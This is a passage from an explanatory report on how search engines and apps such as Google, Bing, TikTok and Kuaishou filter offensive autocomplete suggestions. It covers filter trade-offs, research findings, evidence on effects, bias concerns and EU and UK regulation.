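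The company then combines several blocking methods. A list of banned words is fast but crude, since "scum" is an insult after a person's name but harmless in "what is pond scum". A list of banned whole queries is precise, and a moderator can add to it immediately, but it doesn't stop the same insult in different words. Rules can block queries that combine a person's name with a listed disparaging term. Trained models catch more variations but make more mistakes.

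Removing suggestions one at a time can also fail, because the next suggestion moves up. In the invented cat example, "why are cats evil" moved up when a filter blocked the question about cucumbers. If the replacement is also offensive and the filter misses it, the removal achieves nothing. One solution is to hide the whole list when the top of it contains more than a set number of bad suggestions. Hazen and colleagues observed that neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". An empty list can therefore mean that the filter found several offensive suggestions and the rest were hidden in case it had missed others.

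### Harm that depends on context

A filter that checks each suggestion alone will miss some of the harm. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran experiments with paid online judges, varying what the user had typed, what the user might have been looking for and which suggestions appeared. Some suggestions were objectionable whatever the user had typed, while others were objectionable only because of the words typed before them.

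Hazen and colleagues give the example of "why do teens" being completed with "commit suicide". Someone researching suicide prevention might search for exactly that. But a person who has typed "why do teens" could be about to ask why teens sleep late, and nothing they have typed mentions suicide. The same applies to "can you purchase" being completed with "a gun online".

Companies often train filters on queries that people have labelled as acceptable or not. If the labellers see only the finished query, they will approve the question about teenagers, and the filter will learn to allow it. Olteanu and colleagues warn that this method could leave blind spots. A filter trained this way would probably also allow "Nikkie as a boy", which TikTok recommended under a trans woman's videos.

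A suggestion can be harmful because of the results it leads to, even when its wording is harmless. In 2016 Google suggested "did the holocaust happen", a question with a plain factual answer, and the top result was a neo-Nazi site. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the results and withholding any suggestion that leads to pornography, malware or incitement to violence. The check has to be repeated because people can manipulate the results for an innocent query after it has passed.

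Whether a suggestion is acceptable can also depend on whether it is true and when it appears. Suggesting a person's name after "serial killer" is defamatory unless the person was one, in which case it is a reasonable history question. Hazen and colleagues propose checking such claims against a trusted database. They also suggest relaxing the filter for offensive phrases that are currently in the news, and for questions about people long dead, such as whether Woodrow Wilson was a racist.

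Even with the full context, people disagree about how harmful a suggestion might be, which Olteanu and colleagues found to be one reason that bad suggestions are hard to locate. The disagreement seems to be mostly about borderline cases. In the interviews with 20 search users that Information Matters summarises, participants broadly supported removing plainly unacceptable suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, but struggled to say where the line should be for the rest.

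Companies often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, which works badly for insults that only one group recognises. "Black and tan" is a beer cocktail to most Americans, while in Ireland it recalls a British force notorious for its brutality. Suppose 2 percent of labellers belong to the group that a phrase insults, and five labellers, chosen at random, judge each phrase. The chance that at least one of the five belongs to the group is

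1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

The chance that three or more do, enough to win the vote by themselves, is about 1 in 13,000, so a phrase that offends only that group will almost always pass.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can show a suggestion it should have blocked or block one it should have shown. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a search service has 105 possible suggestions about Muslims. Eighty are harmless, such as "what do muslims eat during ramadan", and 20 are insults. All 100 of these contain the word "muslim" in some form. The other five are insults that use a slur or a deliberate misspelling instead. The service considers two filters. One blocks every suggestion that contains "muslim", and the other blocks only those that also contain a term from a list of insults.

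| Filter | Insults blocked | Insults displayed | Harmless suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Group's name | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Group's name plus a listed insult | 15 | 10 | 4 |

Blocking the name stops most of the insults, but it also removes suggestions for people who want to know about Ramadan. The five insults that remain don't contain the ordinary name. The narrower filter keeps nearly all the harmless suggestions but lets through twice as many insults. The four harmless suggestions it hides may be for something like a book with an insult in its title.

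The choice between them depends on how bad an insult is compared with a missing suggestion. Suppose displaying one insult is c times as bad as hiding one harmless suggestion. The total harm is then 5c + 80 with the name filter and 10c + 4 with the narrower one. These are equal when c is 15.2, so the name filter is better only if displaying one insult is worse than hiding about 15 harmless suggestions. A company worried about bad press will probably set c high, since a screenshot of an insult can become news, while a missing question about Ramadan rarely does. People searching for information about the group, including its own members, then lose harmless suggestions.

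Real filters miss some abusive searches and block some harmless ones. Hazen and colleagues found insults in Bing's logs disguised as "eediot" and "a pos". They also list harmless searches that look like abuse, including "stupid girl jennifer nettles", which refers to a song, and "prince william trash", which is probably about waste collection in a Virginia county.

Over-removal is harder to notice when a language model generates the suggestions, because the model can replace a blocked suggestion with something blander and leave no gap. Herlihy and colleagues use the term "sanitization" for a harm that can arise when a user's request fits poorly with the designer's aims or the model's tendencies.

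### Suggestions from link text

A service could take its suggestions from the clickable text of web links instead of filtering what people type, an approach Djoerd Hiemstra tested in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*. This would break the feedback loop between accepted suggestions and the query log, because clicking a suggestion doesn't change the pages it came from.

Hiemstra took the link text from about half a billion English pages and kept phrases that occurred at least 15 times. He compared them with queries from AOL's 2006 log by how high each list ranked the full query in 952 test searches. The scores use the same scale as Bar-Yossef and Kraus's test, where 1 means the person's query always came first.

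| Typed so far | Past queries | Link text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 5 characters | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 2 words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| 5 words | 0.366 | 0.443 |

Link text did better in the tests of two or more words, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. It supplied 46 million different suggestions, while the log supplied 3.3 million. And when a query was shorter than the test's word count, the system received the whole query. The queries averaged 2.6 words, so many of the tests with more words measured whether the list contained the query, and a list 14 times as long is more likely to contain it. A modern search company's log would be far larger than AOL's.

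Despite the title, Hiemstra did not measure misinformation, which he leaves to future work. He acknowledges that people can manipulate links too. Web pages also contain many rumours and prejudices, though a phrase has to appear in 15 links before this method suggests it. New subjects would probably be slow to appear, which would make suggestions less useful for news but would help in the first hours of a false rumour.

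### A model that learns to withhold suggestions

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, instead uses one language model to both write and filter suggestions. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes up to four completions for each prefix, using the person's earlier searches. The team trained it to filter its own output because checking with a second model would take too long.

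During training, a separate judging model scored each completion the language model produced. The team then inserted a marker meaning "reject" between the completions that passed a threshold and those that failed. For each pair in which A should rank above B, the training penalty is

−log [P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))],

where P is the probability the model gives to each. Good completions should rank above the marker, and the marker above bad ones. If the model gives a good completion a probability of 0.20 and the marker 0.05, the fraction is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.22. If the probabilities are the other way round, the penalty is 1.61, so training pushes the model to correct the order. In use, the app discards everything that ranks below the marker. If nothing ranks above it, the list is empty.

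In a test on 10,000 searches, the chance that a list contained at least one "toxic" completion fell from 19.31 to 6.55 percent. These figures are adjusted so that a model doesn't look better merely by offering fewer completions. But "toxic" here covers typing errors as well as sexual and politically sensitive content. Query logs are full of misspellings, so this broad definition probably explains why the ordinary method of ranking past queries by popularity did worse than either version, at 26.31 percent, but produced fewer unsafe suggestions than a language model in the app-search system by Yuan and colleagues.

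Filtering made the model slightly less useful overall. The four completions included the query a person went on to choose 31.70 percent of the time without filtering and 29.42 percent with it. On prefixes the team had classed as toxic, the share fell from 13.58 to 4.18 percent. The filter therefore removed more than two-thirds of the correct predictions for those prefixes, but the team expected this and regards it as an improvement for users.

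People also reviewed 3,000 displayed suggestions. The share of bad ones was 0.81 percentage points lower with the new system than with the existing one. Typing errors, meaningless repetition and irrelevance accounted for 0.57 points of the reduction, sexual content for 0.21 and misinformation for 0.04. Even if the reviewers looked at 3,000 suggestions from each system, the drop in misinformation would be about one suggestion. Kuaishou did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell whether the new system removed nearly all sexual suggestions or only a small share of them.

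The company then gave the system to 20 percent of its users for 15 days. They clicked on suggestions 4.08 percent more often than a comparison group and made 4.4 percent more searches. This is good evidence that a company can filter generated suggestions without losing business, but clicks don't measure harm. A company can also use the method to enforce whatever rule it chooses. Kuaishou's model is meant to return nothing for politically sensitive prefixes as well as sexual ones.

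### Whether filtering reduces harm

The Kuaishou results, like most evidence on filtering, are about what the search box displays. Google's suggestions about COVID-19 conspiracy theories disappeared in 2020, but nobody recorded whether fewer people came to believe the theories.

Hiemstra cites the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who found that people asked Google whether Jews are evil about 10 percent less often in the 12 months after it removed the suggestion than in the 12 months before. If the removal caused the drop, the suggestion had prompted about 10 percent of those searches, and people would have made the rest without it.

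The comparison has no control group, so the fall might have happened anyway. The real effect could also be larger than 10 percent, because newspapers around the world reported the story just as Google acted, and some readers must have typed the question to see what happened. A similar suggestion, "are muslims bad", remained for a time, so comparing searches for the two questions over the same months would help separate the effect of removal from a general trend, although the publicity affected them differently.

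The benefit of filtering a suggestion depends partly on the search results it leads to. The stereotyped question that Subtirelu followed led to mostly honest answers, so removing it might spare people an insult but also keep some from reading a correction. Removing "did the holocaust happen" would have been a clearer gain when a neo-Nazi site was the top result. Improving the results also helps people who type the question themselves.

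Google could measure the effects of filtering directly by filtering a category of suggestions for a random group of users and comparing their searches and visits to unreliable sites with those of other users. A survey could compare the two groups' beliefs. Leaving severe insults unfiltered for some users would be hard to justify, but Google could test borderline suggestions that it might reasonably keep or remove. Hazen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how much moderation affected users' satisfaction, and no published experiment appears to have settled that or the larger question of harm.

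### Are the removals themselves biased?

Critics of filtering say that it gives companies a hidden way to favour some people. Their best argument is that a filter can do this even when nobody intends it. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure whose most common completions after "is" are "a liar", "a joke" and "evil". A filter against insults removes all three, and the next suggestions are "back", "right" and "awesome", which makes the list look like promotion.

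A rule that is the same for everyone can also help some people more than others. Suppose six of the ten suggestions for one candidate are disparaging, and two of the ten for a rival. If the filter removes them all, the first candidate gains more. Whether that is unfair depends on why people made the searches. They may have been looking into a real scandal, which the filter has now hidden from the suggestions, or opponents may have searched in bulk to plant the phrases, in which case the filter has only undone the damage.

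The people who help run a filter can also bias it. Labellers may find "is corrupt" more offensive after the name of a politician they like. Users who lean one way may report insults to their own side more often, and the company will then remove more of those. Hazen and colleagues recommend removing the same form of insult for everyone once someone reports it. Google says it also removes closely related suggestions, but it doesn't explain how closely related they must be.

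Google defends its filtering by saying that its rules apply regardless of political party, and that removing a suggestion doesn't stop anyone from searching or change the results. A small PolitiFact test in 2016 supported the claim about party. People can still search for what they want, but someone who has never heard of a scandal won't type its name. Google also removes suggestions because they affect people who weren't looking for them, so it can't rely completely on the argument that people can still search.

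Removing nothing isn't neutral either, because it would give the most visibility to whoever attracts the most abuse and leave the paid manipulation of suggestions unchecked. Hazen and colleagues propose removing praise as well as insults, so that only neutral suggestions remain. That would deal with the flattering list, but it would also make the search box duller and require more judgements about what counts as neutral.

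The evidence on political bias fits an evenly applied rule with uneven effects better than deliberate favouritism. The audits contain stronger evidence that filtering differs between social groups and between languages. More openness would make both kinds of bias easier to check. The search users in the interviews wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion and to get an explanation when they reported one. All of them thought the reporting tools were too hard to find. Google tells people who report a suggestion that it reviews their feedback but might not remove the suggestion, and its instructions don't mention a reply.

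### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers some of these complaints, though it does not mention search suggestions by name. *TikTok Search Recommendations* argues that three of the Act's articles apply to TikTok's suggested searches. Article 16 requires services to let people report material they consider illegal, Article 25 prohibits designs that deceive or manipulate users, and Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations.

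The case under Article 27 looks strongest, since TikTok names only two of the factors it uses. Article 16 is harder to apply. Viewers could not report every recommendation, and the menu for recommendations in the comments offered choices such as "not interested" and "inappropriate content". But a phrase such as "Nikkie as a boy" is probably legal in most countries, so a better form for reporting illegal content might not get it removed. Advertisers have more protection, because TikTok tells them when it rejects a keyword and lets them appeal.

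Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms and search engines, including TikTok and Google Search, to assess the serious risks their services create, such as risks to elections and children, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company could therefore have to act on a harmful pattern of suggestions even if each one is legal. In December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential vote, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, including the manipulation of its recommendation systems. The case concerned recommendations in general, so it may not settle what the Act requires for suggested searches.

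British rules are more specific. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom's codes for search services recommend that large general search engines let users easily report predictive suggestions that lead to illegal content, and stop displaying a suggestion if the report is justified. The code on protecting children makes similar recommendations for material such as self-harm and pornography. Companies can meet their legal duties in other ways, but following the codes is the simplest way to show compliance.

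These measures begin with a report from a user, so someone has to see the suggestion first, a weakness they share with Germany's 2013 rule. They cover search engines, but Ofcom regulates TikTok mainly as a service where people share videos. The sexual search suggestions that Global Witness found on accounts registered to 13-year-olds therefore probably fall under TikTok's general duty to protect children, not under the measure written for suggestions.
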